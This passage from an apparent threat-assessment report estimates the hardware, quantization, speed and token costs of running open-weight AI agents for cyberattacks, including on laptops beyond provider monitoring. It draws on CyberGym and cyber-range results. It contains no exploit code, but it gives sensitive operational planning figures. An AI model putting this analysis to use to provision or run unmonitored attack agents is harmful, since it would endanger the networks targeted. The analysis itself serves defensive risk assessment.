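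Running the experts from disk is far slower. With a fast solid-state drive that delivers 10 GB per second, the same model generates less than one token per second, and a million tokens take at least 13 days. Prefill is also slow, because a few thousand new tokens together use almost every expert. Each turn of the agent therefore requires reading most of the 372 GB, which takes more than half a minute. Somebody with no deadline could use ordinary memory for a long attack run, but disk is practical only for short tasks.

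### How 8-bit and 4-bit formats work

A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, and an 8-bit number 256. To cover weights of different sizes, quantization methods divide the weights into blocks and store one scale for each block. In a simple integer format, the stored number *q* and the scale *s* give an approximation of the original weight *w*:

*w* ≈ *s* × *q*

If the scale is 0.1, a weight of 0.234 is stored as 2, and the model later uses 0.2 in its place. The rounding error can be as large as half the scale. One unusually large weight raises the scale for its whole block, which makes the other weights in the block less precise. Smaller blocks limit this loss of precision to fewer weights but need more scales. Floating-point formats such as FP8 (8 bits), NVFP4 and MXFP4 (both 4 bits) place their values closer together near zero, where most weights lie.

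The scales take up space, and publishers often leave sensitive layers at higher precision. The 4-bit files of Qwen3.8-27B therefore average about five bits per parameter and take 16–17 GB, while the formula gives 13.5 GB. Shrinking the file doesn't always make the model faster. The chip has to convert 4-bit integer weights back before it multiplies them. García-Carrasco and colleagues found that this format halved the running time of a dense model but made a mixture-of-experts model about 1.6 times slower.

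Most quantized models are made by rounding the weights of a finished model, often using sample text to find which rounding errors hurt its output most. A developer can also simulate the rounding during training so that the model adapts to it. Moonshot did this for Kimi K3 and for an earlier model. The earlier model's card, *Kimi K2 Thinking*, describes the 4-bit version as lossless and claims stable behavior over 200 to 300 consecutive tool calls. If Moonshot's own claims hold, an attacker who downloads the 4-bit weights of such a model loses no performance to quantization.

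### Why small errors may matter more to an agent

An agent that gets each step right 99.9% of the time and can't recover from a wrong one would complete 300 steps in 74% of runs. If its accuracy fell to 99.8% per step, it would complete them in only 55%. A test of single answers would hardly detect that 0.1-point drop in accuracy.

Agents recover from many errors by trying again, so the final score can hide the extra mistakes that quantization causes. Jang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Flat Score, Amplified Failures*, tested this with simulated customer-service work. At 16 bits, 19.5% of the tool calls by Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, named a tool that the agent didn't have. At 4 bits, 38.3% did. The success rate fell only from 66.7% to 65.4%, because the benchmark allows ten failed calls per run. When the researchers counted only successes with at most two failed calls, the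 4-bit version scored 16.7 points lower. Models from the Qwen3.6 family rarely made this mistake at 16 bits, and quantization didn't make it significantly more common.

An intruder on a monitored network may be able to make closer to two errors than ten before being caught. A quantized model that makes more errors than the original could therefore match it on a cyber range without defenders but do worse against a company that has them.

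### What the measurements show

At 8 bits, the loss in quality is usually too small to detect. Jang and colleagues found no significant drop in scores, and Qwen says its 8-bit Qwen3.8-27B gets nearly identical results to the original. *Towards Efficient Agents* (2025) reports an exception. Moving a research agent from 16 bits to 8 cut the time per step from 45 seconds to 30, but raised the time spent recovering from errors from 5 seconds to 55.

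Average scores fall slightly at 4 bits. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *QuantClaw*, compared six models on 104 agent tasks. GLM-5 scored 0.713 at 8 bits and 0.723 at 4, while the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 fell from 0.427 to 0.411. Zhang and colleagues conclude that larger models tolerate quantization better, but the trend is loose, since the biggest loss, from 0.637 to 0.603, was in a 30-billion-parameter model. Coding and terminal tasks, which make up most of an attack agent's work, were among the most sensitive.

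A quantized model can also score about the same as the original while solving problems differently. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues (2026) gave programming problems to four older models and found no statistically significant loss of accuracy at 4 bits. But after one type of quantization, the number of problems the smallest model solved without running any code fell from 17 to zero, while the number it solved by running and revising its code rose from 10 to 25. The extra runs and revisions would take an attacker more time and tokens.

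There is little evidence on how quantization affects recovery from errors. *Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs* (Hu, 2026) compared 8-bit and 4-bit versions of two small models on twenty tasks. For one model, the 4-bit version's rate of recovery from tool failures ranged from 35 percentage points lower to 50 percentage points higher than the 8-bit version's, depending on the prompt.

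Quantizing a model below 4 bits reduces its performance much more on long tasks than on short ones, at least with most methods. Kim (2026) collected results in *NariQ* for Qwen3.8-27B on DeepSWE, a set of 113 programming tasks that each take an agent about 150 tool calls, and on Terminal-Bench, which tests work at the command line. One 3-bit version came within a point of the original on competition mathematics but solved only 63% as many DeepSWE tasks. Kim's own method, NariQ, uses the tokens the model writes during agent sessions to choose what to preserve, while many other methods use short web texts. The table gives each version's result as a percentage of the 16-bit model's.

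| Version | Bits per weight | DeepSWE | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsloth UD-IQ4_XS | 4.16 | 90% | 94% |
| Unsloth UD-Q3_K_XL | 3.80 | 93% | 96% |
| GSQ-RCO IQ3_XXS | 3.00 | 63% | 87% |
| Unsloth UD-IQ2_S | 2.50 | 54% | 75% |
| NariQ | 3.00 | 107% | 102% |
| NariQ | 2.50 | 105% | 96% |
| NariQ | 2.00 | 75% | 84% |

The NariQ rows come from Kim's harness, with one attempt per DeepSWE task, and the other rows come from tests by Unsloth, a company that publishes compressed models. Scores above 100% are within the noise. If the result holds for other models, a good agent fits in 8.4 GB. *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026), a study of three models using tools in Polish, advises never going below 3 bits for agents. The result also weakens that advice, which may apply only to the usual quantization methods.

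Long contexts have had less testing. PhalaCloud reports that its 4-bit GLM-5.3 matched the original on science questions (91.9% against 91.7%) but scored 73.0% on reasoning over long documents, where the original scored 76.3%. PhalaCloud took the original's scores from another tester, so differences in setup may explain part of the gap. The 4-bit copy did find all three facts hidden in prompts of about 930,000 tokens. *QUASAR* (2026) tests another risk for long runs, that a 4-bit model will keep writing until it hits its output limit. How often this happened depended on the quantization method.

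No one appears to have published a test of a large open model at 4 bits on a multi-step cyber range. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 at 8 bits, but an attacker with a single 640 GB server would need the 4-bit version. In tests on programming and office work, 4-bit quantization appears to reduce performance only modestly, but the loss could be larger over hundreds of dependent steps.

### Small and large models on security tasks

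García-Carrasco and colleagues provide the best evidence on small models. They ran twelve versions of Qwen models, with 4 to 35 billion parameters, on ten tasks from CyberGym. In each task, the agent gets a program's source code and a description of a known flaw, and must produce an input that crashes the program. Every version attempted each task three times, with a two-hour limit per attempt.

Even the model with 4 billion parameters succeeded in 14 of its 30 attempts, though almost any input works in two of the ten tasks. On the four hardest tasks, the models with 4 and 9 billion parameters never succeeded, while Qwen3.8-27B at 8 bits did best, with 8 successes in 12 attempts. Qwen3.5-27B, from two generations earlier, succeeded only once at 16 bits, although the two 27-billion-parameter models need the same amount of memory at the same precision.

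Quantization hardly changed the number of successes, and it sometimes helped under the time limit. Qwen3.8-27B wrote 41.5 tokens per second at 8 bits and 23.3 at 16 bits. On the hard tasks, the 16-bit version ran out of time in seven of its 12 attempts and succeeded in four. On the six easier tasks, the 8-bit version succeeded in 13 of 18 attempts and the 16-bit version in 17. In some of its failed runs, the 8-bit version had started a program without a time limit, and the program never returned.

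In almost every run the researchers examined, including the failed ones, the model identified the right flaw. The models had more trouble turning that knowledge into a working input. In one run, the agent submitted 243 different files, all with the same wrong first byte, and repeated nearly the same reasoning each time. After two failed submissions, the chance that the next one would work settled at about 3%.

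Large models do better on the full CyberGym benchmark, where Z.AI reports 84.5% for GLM-5.3 and 77.2% for GLM-5.2, but these scores can't be compared directly with results on ten selected tasks. In *DeepSeek v4 thinks different, which increases open-weight hacking capabilities*, Lebovic (2026) compared two sizes of one model family on ten penetration-testing scenarios, where the agent has to find a flaw and exploit it. DeepSeek's smaller V4 Flash never achieved a full exploit, although Lebovic considers it a capable agent. The larger V4-Pro did better, and some of its successes were in scenarios where GLM-5.1 failed. Flash had beaten V4-Pro in Kassianik and colleagues' tests on short Cybench challenges, so a small model's results on short exercises don't reliably predict how it does on longer ones.

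### Can a laptop run an attack?

Resilience argues that Qwen3.8-27B has reduced the cost of an agentic attack to the price of a laptop. The 4-bit file fits on consumer hardware, where no provider can monitor the model's use or cut it off. The programmer Simon Willison measured 15 to 30 tokens per second on a MacBook Pro and a DGX Spark. Resilience describes this as fast enough for an agent that works overnight, and adds that a low success rate does not protect targets when an attacker can make a thousand attempts for the cost of electricity.

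The claims about memory and speed hold up fairly well. In García-Carrasco and colleagues' hard tasks, only about 1.3% of the tokens Qwen3.8-27B processed were output. The fewest tokens any model has needed to finish AISI's range "The Last Ones" is 30 million. At the same ratio, about 400,000 of those would be output, which a laptop could generate in four to seven hours. The output of a 100-million-token run would take about half a day to a day. Processing the input (prefill) and waiting for tools would add to these times.

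It is much less certain whether the model is skilled enough. Resilience cites a score from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that puts the compressed model ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 on general agent work, but the score doesn't measure skill at attacks. Qwen's model card gives no security scores. García-Carrasco and colleagues used a 96 GB workstation card and didn't test Qwen3.8-27B at 4 bits, so their results don't cover the file that fits on a laptop. In the developers' own tests, the model scored 42.2% on the programming benchmark DeepSWE, close to GLM-5.2's 46.2%. GLM-5.2 stalled at step 11 of 32 on "The Last Ones", and there is no evidence that a model of similar ability would get further.

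A laptop would need two to four months to make a thousand attempts at the hard CyberGym tasks. The median attempt produced about 150,000 tokens of output, which takes a laptop between 1.4 and 2.8 hours. Many of the attempts would repeat the same mistake, although starting fresh sometimes helped. On one task, an agent submitted 243 useless files, but another run of the same model got the first byte right and succeeded on its eighth try.

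A laptop can therefore run an agent that reproduces known flaws and handles other short, well-defined tasks, but nobody has shown such an agent completing an attack on a whole network with a local model. The insurer Resilience concedes that the attacks it cites as precedents didn't require open-weight models. Among its customers, AI has so far increased losses mainly by helping criminals deceive people, which depends more on convincing writing than on long chains of technical steps.

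## Generation speed and the cost of each token

A laptop generates 15 to 30 tokens per second for one user. A data-center server can generate several hundred per second for one user or thousands per second in total for many users, but not both at once. How an attacker handles this trade-off largely determines how long an attack run takes and what each token costs.

### Why memory limits the speed

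Each parameter that the chips fetch for a token takes part in only one multiplication and one addition. A modern AI chip can do several hundred such operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte, so when serving a single user it spends most of its time waiting for data. Memory bandwidth therefore limits GLM-5 at 4 bits to about 3,000 tokens per second on eight Nvidia B200 chips (64,000 GB per second ÷ 21 GB per token), as SemiAnalysis calculated. At 8 bits, each token requires about 42 GB, which halves the limit to about 1,500. Eight of the older H200 chips read 38,400 GB per second, so their limit at 8 bits is about 900.

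Real systems are much slower than these theoretical speeds. In August 2026, the best result for GLM-5 with a conventional inference engine (the software that runs the model) was 256 tokens per second with prompts of about 1,000 tokens, and 181 with prompts of about 8,000. At 256 tokens per second, each token takes almost four milliseconds. Reading the weights accounts for less than a tenth of that time, since the theoretical limit is a third of a millisecond per token.

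The rest is mostly overhead. A conventional engine divides the work into thousands of small programs and launches them one after another. Each has to start up, wait for earlier results and write its own intermediate result back to memory. The chips also have to exchange results. *Serving GLM-5.2 for Agentic Workloads on llm-d* describes two exchanges in each of the model's 78 layers when every layer is split across chips, or 156 per token. To reach 3,000 tokens per second, each exchange would have to finish in about two microseconds, even if nothing else took any time. Memory bandwidth grows two- to threefold with each chip generation, but the delay before the first data arrives has not improved, so newer chips help less than their bandwidth suggests.

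Better software can remove some of this overhead. TileRT, a specialized engine, combines all decoding steps into one continuously running program. Running GLM-5 at 8 bits on eight B200s, it reached 340 tokens per second on the longer prompts and 494 on the shorter ones, about a third of the theoretical limit. However, it can serve only one request at a time, and in August it supported only GLM-5, GLM-5.1 and one DeepSeek model. Its developers must rework much of the program whenever a model's architecture changes.

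Another way to speed up generation is speculative decoding, which can get several tokens from each reading of the weights. A small draft model, or an extra part of the main model, guesses the next few tokens. The main model checks all the guesses in one pass and keeps the ones it accepts. With three guesses per pass, Ayoub and colleagues got 2.95 tokens per pass from GLM-5.2, but the median time between tokens fell by only about half. One reason may be that different tokens need different experts, so the chips have to read more weights to check several guesses (Patel, Quilici and Shan, *InferenceX v2*, 2026). Patel and colleagues found that speculative decoding caused no significant loss of accuracy in DeepSeek R1, an older open-weight model. Developers increasingly publish the drafting component along with the weights, so an attacker who hosts the model can get this speedup without training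 one.

Chips built for speed raise the limit on generation speed by keeping the weights in much faster memory on the chip. Cerebras' chip can read 21 million GB per second from this memory but holds only 44 GB, so GLM-5 at 4 bits would need at least nine chips. Few attackers could assemble such a system, but attackers might be able to buy tokens from a provider that has one.

### Sharing the machine

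Batching spreads each reading of the weights over many users, which is the main reason hosted tokens are cheap. With a mixture-of-experts model, it saves less when there are few users. DeepSeek R1 uses eight of 256 experts per layer for each token, or about 3%. Patel and colleagues found that 32 users activated about 50 to 60% of the experts. The server therefore reads 16 to 19 times as much expert data as it would for one user, but generates 32 times as many tokens. Once most experts are active, more users add little reading. Users also share the fixed delays, such as the time to launch those small programs.

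Each user receives tokens more slowly as the batch grows. InferenceX, SemiAnalysis' public benchmark, measures this by running a model at many levels of load and plotting speed per user (interactivity) against throughput per chip. In one configuration, according to SemiAnalysis, raising the speed per user about tenfold, from about 25 to 260 tokens per second, cut throughput per chip to about a thirtieth, from about 5,900 to 200 tokens per second.

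Large installations can add users with less loss of speed. Ayoub and colleagues served GLM-5.2 on 64 H200s and doubled simultaneous requests from 64 to 128. Total output rose by 71%, while the median time between one user's tokens rose only from 15.5 to 19.1 milliseconds.

### From throughput to cost

A machine with a given throughput processes 3,600 times that many tokens in an hour. Dividing its hourly price by this number gives the cost of one token, so

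cost per million tokens = hourly price × 10⁶ ÷ (3,600 × throughput)

Signal65's *From Dense to Mixture of Experts* uses the same formula. At an illustrative price of $3 per chip-hour, a million tokens cost $0.14 when generated at 5,900 tokens per second and $4.17 at 200 tokens per second.

The same pattern appears on a single chip. Signal65's *AI On-Premises* (2025) reports how fast one H200 ran OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b with different numbers of simultaneous requests. The last column applies the $3 price to its results.

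| Requests at once | Tokens per second, each | Tokens per second, total | Cost per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 190 | 190 | $4.39 |
| 8 | 95 | 760 | $1.10 |
| 32 | 51 | 1,632 | $0.51 |
| 128 | 21 | 2,668 | $0.31 |

Going from 32 to 128 requests saves only 20 cents per million tokens and makes each user wait more than twice as long, so a provider has little reason to fill the machine completely.

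Commercial prices follow this curve too. Patel and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek R1 on B200s costs about $0.56 per million output tokens at 50 tokens per second per user, and about $4 at 125. When Anthropic introduced a "fast mode" for Claude Opus 4.6, it charged roughly 6 to 12 times the normal price for 2.5 times the speed. Patel and colleagues argue that the speedup required only smaller batches on the same chips.

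InferenceX's cost figures look much lower than most prices an attacker would see, for two reasons. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 — B200 vs H100 Performance per Dollar* explains that the figures are based on what a very large cloud company pays to own a chip ($1.17 an hour for an H100 and $1.73 for a B200), and that this cost is divided by all tokens, including the input. In a test with 8,000 input tokens for every 1,000 output tokens, dividing the cost by output tokens alone gives a cost per token nine times the published figure.

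### One agent or many

A lone attacker who rents a whole server gets high speed but pays for all the capacity that other users would normally share. Lambda, a company that rents out AI servers, ran GLM-5.1 on eight B200 chips with 32 requests at a time. Each request received 42 tokens per second, for a total of 1,345. At $3 per chip per hour, the server would cost $24 an hour, or about $5 per million output tokens.

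A single agent on such a server might get around 200 tokens per second. It would write a million tokens in 1.4 hours, for about $33. With 32 agents running at once, each would need 6.6 hours to write a million tokens. The server would cost $159 over that time, or about $5 per million tokens. Running one agent alone would therefore be almost five times faster for that agent, but cost almost seven times as much per token.

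An attacker can get much of this saving without running hundreds of agents. SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5.3 744B — B200 vs MI355X* gives results for GLM-5.3 on B200s with AgentX, the part of InferenceX that replays recorded agent sessions. About five agents could run at once at 203 tokens per second each, or about 14 at 98 tokens per second each. Going from five agents to 14 roughly halved the cost per million tokens, including input tokens, from $0.11 to $0.056.

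This favors attackers who can use many agents at once. A criminal targeting dozens of companies can use a rented server's full capacity, and so can someone trying many approaches to the same software flaw. An attack that needs one long chain of steps against one organization leaves most of that capacity unused, unless the harness can hand parts of the work to subagents. Programming agents already do this often. In the 219 recorded coding sessions that Ayoub and colleagues used, subagents made just over half the requests, usually in groups of about seven.

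The alternative is hosted inference, where the provider batches an attacker's requests with those of other customers. A small attacker running its own hardware can't match a provider's cost per token. Ayoub and colleagues calculate a cost of $3.55 per million output tokens for GLM-5.2 at about 40 tokens per second per user, with H200s at $2.71 an hour. That figure assumes constant load on 64 chips, which together cost $173 an hour even when idle.

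### Older chips

Most of these results come from B200s. Nvidia's previous-generation H100 can also run large open models but produces far fewer tokens. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 — B200 vs H100* compares the two chips on DeepSeek R1, which is close in size to GLM-5. The costs are per million tokens, including input tokens, and use SemiAnalysis' ownership prices.

| Tokens per second per user | H100: tokens per second per chip | H100: cost | B200: tokens per second per chip | B200: cost |
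|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 739 | $0.44 | 5,215 | $0.092 |
| 71 | 281 | $1.16 | 2,846 | $0.17 |
| 97 | 154 | $2.11 | 1,429 | $0.34 |

A B200 costs about 48% more per hour than an H100 but produces 7 to 10 times as many tokens. If the full cost is attributed to output tokens, an H100 running at 71 tokens per second per user generates a million output tokens for about $10.

Memory seems to explain much of the H100's weakness here. At 8 bits, DeepSeek R1's weights take up about 671 GB, more than the 640 GB in a server with eight H100s. The model therefore has to be split across at least two servers, and data moves much more slowly between servers than between chips in the same server. The H200, from the same generation, has more memory. It processed 1,591 tokens per second at a speed of 50 per user, according to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 — B200 vs H200*. That is more than twice the H100's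 throughput at 45 per user.

The H100 does much better on a model that fits in its memory. With gpt-oss-120b, which has 117 billion parameters and about 5 billion active ones, an H100 processed 6,362 tokens per second in total when each user received 90 per second, and 2,636 when each user received 197. SemiAnalysis found the H200 only 7 to 12% faster. An attacker with old chips can therefore run a mid-sized model quickly, but that model may not be capable enough for a long attack.

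For GLM-5.3 with the long prompts typical of agents, NVIDIA's *GLM-5.3/5.2* lists 61 or 84 output tokens per second per H200, depending on the setup, and 190 or 324 per B200. Each user received about 60 tokens per second in every setup. At $3 per chip-hour for both chips, a million output tokens would cost $10 to $14 on H200s and $2.60 to $4.40 on B200s. Part of the difference comes from quantization, since the H200s ran the model at 8 bits and the B200s at 4.

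The largest published gaps between chip generations overstate the disadvantage for a small attacker. Patel and colleagues found that Nvidia's newest chips delivered up to 65 times as many tokens per dollar as the H100 on DeepSeek R1, but only at 116 tokens per second per user, close to the H100's maximum speed. At 40 tokens per second, they delivered 9.7 times as many. In agent sessions with the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, newer B300 chips did 12 times as well per dollar as older hardware. SemiAnalysis' *Qwen3.5 397B on AgentX* adds that older hardware can still compete when only a few agents run at once. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026), in *AgentX*, found the same with DeepSeek V4-Pro: the H200 was competitive per dollar at low load but fell behind at high load because it had too little memory.

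Expensive racks also lose their advantage when there are few users. Patel and colleagues found that at 60 tokens per second per user, each chip in a 72-chip rack produced almost three times as many tokens as one in an ordinary B200 server. At 130 tokens per second, the batches were small enough for eight chips to handle, so the rack had almost no advantage. One server with enough memory is usually the better choice for an attacker running a handful of agents.

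### When speed limits an attack

An agent that writes 50 tokens per second without pausing produces 4.3 million tokens a day, which is a lot compared with the output attack runs have needed. The shortest completed run of AISI's range "The Last Ones" used about 30 million tokens, of which perhaps 400,000 were output. A human expert would need about 20 hours for that attack, so an agent would match the expert's pace at about six output tokens per second if it never had to wait for anything else.

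An agent has to wait for its tools, because scanning a network or compiling a program takes the same time however fast the model is. In the coding sessions used by Ayoub and colleagues, the median gap between an agent's turns was 2 seconds, but a tenth of the gaps lasted at least 24 seconds and one in a hundred lasted at least 11 minutes. The agent wrote a median of 317 tokens per turn, and at that rate a run of 400,000 tokens takes about 1,260 turns. If 90% of the waits last 2 seconds and 10% last 24 seconds, waiting adds about an hour and a half to the run.

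| Tokens per second | Writing 400,000 tokens | With waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22 hours | 24 hours |
| 50 | 2.2 hours | 3.7 hours |
| 200 | 33 minutes | 2.0 hours |
| 340 | 20 minutes | 1.8 hours |

The times exclude prefill. Going from 5 to 50 tokens per second saves most of a day, while going from 200 to 340 saves about 14 minutes. Attacks that depend on slower tools would gain even less from a faster model. Speeds much above 200 are also hard to reach. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens* lists no chip that reached 200 tokens per second per user with DeepSeek V4-Pro in agent sessions.

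A lone attacker who rents by the hour pays less with a faster model because the run ends sooner. On the $24-an-hour server, the run in the table would cost $89 at 50 tokens per second and $49 at 200. Providers have the opposite incentive because giving each user more speed reduces the number of tokens they can sell.

Token generation is rarely too slow for an attack to beat a patch deadline. In 2021, the US cybersecurity agency CISA gave federal agencies two weeks by default to fix recent flaws that attackers were known to be using. In two weeks, an agent at 50 tokens per second could write 60 million tokens, enough for as many as 150 runs of the length above. Only much bigger jobs on slow machines would miss the deadline. By AISI's rule of thumb, a task that takes a human a week takes an agent billions of tokens. If 1.3% of a billion tokens were output, generating that output would take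 three days at 50 tokens per second and 30 days at five.

An agent has much less time once it is detected. If defenders remove it an hour after the first alert, then with the waits assumed above, it would complete about 340 turns in that hour at 50 tokens per second and about 620 at 200 tokens per second. Quadrupling the speed therefore less than doubles the number of turns. A faster agent may also set off the first alert sooner, because it does more on the network each minute.

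## Long context and cached tokens

In an attack run of 30 million tokens, the agent may write only about 400,000. The rest is input, mostly history that the harness resends every turn, so the cost of a long run depends heavily on how well the KV cache works.

### How the total grows

If the first prompt is *c*₀ tokens long and each turn adds *d* tokens, the prompt at turn *i* has *c*₀ + *d*(*i* − 1) tokens. Over *n* turns, the model processes

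total input = *n* × *c*₀ + *d* × *n*(*n* − 1)/2

The first term is the starting context, which the harness submits *n* times. The second term counts each addition once for every later turn. With a starting context of 10,000 tokens, growth of 1,000 tokens per turn and 130 turns, the total is 1.3 million + 8.4 million, or about 9.7 million tokens. The final history has only about 140,000 distinct tokens, so the model processes each one about 70 times on average. Doubling the run to 260 turns nearly quadruples the total, to 36 million.

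Prompts in real programming sessions grow faster than this. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues) analyzed 4,265 sessions in which 43 developers used Claude Code or Codex. When a prompt grew from one turn to the next, it grew by 1,700 to 1,800 tokens on average. LMCache (2026) describes a separate set of 739 Claude Code conversations, in which the median prompt started at about 20,000 tokens and ended at 115,000. An agent that starts at 20,000 tokens and adds 1,750 per turn uses up a budget of 100 million tokens in about 330 turns.

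Output was 0.34% of all tokens in Zhu and colleagues' sessions, compared with 1.3% in the shorter security tasks that García-Carrasco and colleagues ran. At 0.34%, a 100-million-token run has about 340,000 output tokens. Estimates of generation time based on the 1.3% figure may therefore be too high for runs with long histories.

### How much memory the cache takes

The KV cache holds two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every token in each of the model's attention layers. To generate the next token, each layer compares the current token with the keys of earlier tokens and combines the corresponding values. In the 130-turn run, the cache can supply 98.6% of the input.

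In the standard design, the cache takes

bytes per token = 2 × layers × numbers per key × bytes per number

DeepSeek's first large model had 95 layers, 1,024 numbers per key and two bytes per number, which comes to about 389,000 bytes per token. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model that needs only 890 bytes, 437 times less. The table shows what this means for one agent. (The first model could not actually handle prompts this long.)

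| Model | Cache per token | 140,000 tokens | 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V1 | 389,000 bytes | 54 GB | 389 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | about 3,600 bytes | 0.5 GB | 3.6 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 890 bytes | 0.12 GB | 0.9 GB |

According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the V4 models save memory by merging the cache entries of neighboring tokens into one. Some layers then read only the merged entries that seem most relevant to the next token, and all layers keep the most recent tokens unmerged. V4.1-Flash also shares one cache between several layers and stores it in 4-bit numbers. Long contexts also require less computation than before. Going from 4,000 tokens of context to a million raises V4.1-Flash's computation per output token by only a quarter.

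For a lone attacker using one of these models, the cache adds little to the memory needed, because the weights already take up hundreds of gigabytes. It matters more to anyone running many agents at once. A machine with 100 GB of spare memory could hold the million-token histories of about 28 agents running V4-Flash, but not even one if each token took up as much cache as it did in DeepSeek's first model.

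### When the cache overflows or expires

If the cache no longer fits in the chips' memory, the server can move part of it to ordinary computer memory or delete it. Quilici and colleagues report that reloading 32,000 tokens from ordinary memory took about 0.32 seconds in one test, while recomputing took about 2.5 seconds. They also compared two types of chip running DeepSeek V4-Pro. The B300s had room for about 43 million cached tokens, and with 384 simultaneous sessions, 91% of the input was already cached in the chips' memory. The B200s had room for 22 million, and with 196 sessions, only 73% of the input was cached there and almost 20% was in ordinary memory.

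Providers also delete caches that nobody has used for a while. In Zhu and colleagues' sessions, cache misses began after about five minutes without a request, and after an hour almost every request missed. The usual cause was a developer who stopped to read or think. Turns after a user message got 84.4% of their input from the cache, compared with 97.5% for turns after a tool result.

An unsupervised attack agent avoids human pauses, but a slow scan can also let the cache expire. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic charges $0.50 per million cached tokens and $6.25 per million new tokens that it processes and caches for five minutes. With a history of 140,000 tokens, a turn's input costs about 7 cents if the history is still cached and 88 cents if the cache has expired. A few dozen long waits would add noticeably to the bill but would not make the attack unaffordable.

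Even without human pauses, the cache hit rate can fall short of 99%. *TokTier* (2026) reports a rate of 94.2% for a public set of sessions by a fully autonomous programming agent. The agent's tools returned larger blocks of text, according to the paper, because no human trimmed them. At Anthropic's prices, a drop from 99% to 94% raises the cost of input by about half.

Anyone who self-hosts a model also depends on the serving software to manage the cache correctly. Quilici and colleagues describe a flaw in AMD's software that made it discard most of the cache matches it found. Fixing the flaw raised the hit rate on the same sessions from 5.6% to 96.45%. An attacker using the faulty version would have had to recompute almost the entire history at every turn.

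### What AgentX measures

The median request in AgentX's recorded sessions has 142,016 input tokens and 444 output tokens, according to SemiAnalysis' *AgentX Methodology*. SemiAnalysis calculates that the median cache-hit rate would be 99.2% with unlimited memory. The replay keeps the length, timing and repetition of the original prompts but fills them with synthetic text, so it measures speed and cost but not the quality of the agent's work. It also shortens any pause over five minutes, which leaves out most of the expired caches described above.

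The table combines cost figures from SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Inference Costs* and *GLM 5.3 744B — GB300 NVL72 vs MI355X Performance per Dollar*. The GB300 is an Nvidia chip sold in racks of 72, and AMD makes the MI355X. Costs are per million tokens of all kinds.

| Model | Chip | Tokens per second per agent | Cost per million | Cost of 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | GB300 | 50 | $0.011 | $1.10 |
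| DeepSeek V4-Pro | MI355X | 50 | $0.018 | $1.80 |
| Kimi K3 | GB300 | 50 | $0.038 | $3.80 |
| GLM-5.3 | MI355X | 50 | $0.024 | $2.40 |
| GLM-5.3 | GB300 | 136 | $0.036 | $3.60 |
| GLM-5.3 | GB300 | 226 | $0.065 | $6.50 |
| GLM-5.3 | MI355X | 226 | $0.098 | $9.80 |

Hardly any attacker could match these costs. Like InferenceX's other cost figures, they are based on a very large cloud company's ownership costs ($2.31 an hour for a GB300 and $1.50 for an MI355X) and on chips that are busy the whole time. The $0.036 figure for GLM-5.3, for example, requires about 50 agents running at once.

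*Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (Peng, Lin and Lee, 2026) describes a developer who had sole use of four B200 chips for 28 days and processed 906 million tokens with 4-bit copies of GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.2. At a rental price of $16 an hour for all four chips, reserving them for the whole period would cost $11.87 per million tokens. Paying for only 160 hours would lower this to $2.83, still about 50 times the $0.056 that AgentX reports for GLM-5.3 on B200s at 98 tokens per second. At the throughput behind that AgentX figure, the four chips could have processed all 906 million tokens in about seven hours.

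### Why bills for 100 million tokens differ so much

The bill for hosted inference has three parts:

bill = cached tokens × cached price + new tokens × input price + output tokens × output price

For Claude Opus 4.6, the list prices per million tokens are $0.50 for cached input, $5 for new input and $25 for output. New input costs $6.25 if the provider also stores it in the cache. A total of 100 million tokens can therefore cost from $50, if all are cached input, to $2,500, if all are output.

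| Assumed mix of tokens | Cost of 100 million at Opus prices |
|---|---|
| All output | $2,500 |
| All new input, not stored | $500 |
| Zhu and colleagues' Claude sessions | $82 |
| Peng and colleagues' Opus sessions | $57 |
| All cached input | $50 |

AISI's figure of about $85 for a range run with Opus is close to the cost of an ordinary programming session of the same size. In Peng and colleagues' sessions, 99.3% of the input came from the cache, and cached tokens made up $7,601 of the $8,785 bill. Output cost $504, although its price per token was 50 times that of cached tokens.

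Pricing every token as output greatly overstates the cost of an attack. When Claude Mythos Preview came out, the writer Drew Breunig multiplied AISI's budget of 100 million tokens by the model's output price of $125 per million and got $12,500 per attempt. *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* (2026), a blog post, repeated this figure in its title but later corrected it to a few hundred dollars, because Mythos Preview's prices were five times those of Opus. With the token mix from Zhu and colleagues' sessions, the calculation gives about $410.

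The price of cached tokens also explains much of the difference in cost between models. AISI's estimate of $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro is equivalent to 1.2 cents per million tokens, about a fortieth of what Anthropic charges for cached tokens alone. Since most of the tokens in a run are cached, it can be this cheap only if DeepSeek charges very little for them, which is probably possible partly because its cache takes up little memory. The estimate is also close to AgentX's hardware cost of $1.10, so the price can't fall much without more efficient hardware or software.

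AISI's $46 for GLM-5.2 is about 19 times AgentX's $2.40 for GLM-5.3, which has the same architecture. The $46 must already include a discount on most of the tokens, because 100 million tokens of new input would cost $140 at GLM-5.2's list price of $1.40 per million. An attacker whose provider doesn't discount cached tokens would pay at least $140 for the same run.

### Context limits and summaries

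GLM-5.1 accepts about 200,000 tokens of context, while GLM-5.2 and the DeepSeek V4 models accept a million. A harness can stay within such a limit by summarizing the history, which is called compaction. Zhu and colleagues found at least one compaction in 18.4% of Codex sessions and 4.5% of Claude Code sessions, a difference that is consistent with Codex's smaller context window. Most compactions happened in the middle of the agent's work, with no human involved.

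Compaction also makes a token budget last longer. If the harness summarizes the history whenever it reaches *L* tokens and the new prompt has *s* tokens, the average prompt is (*L* + *s*)/2 tokens long. A budget of *B* tokens then lasts for about

turns = 2*B*/(*L* + *s*)

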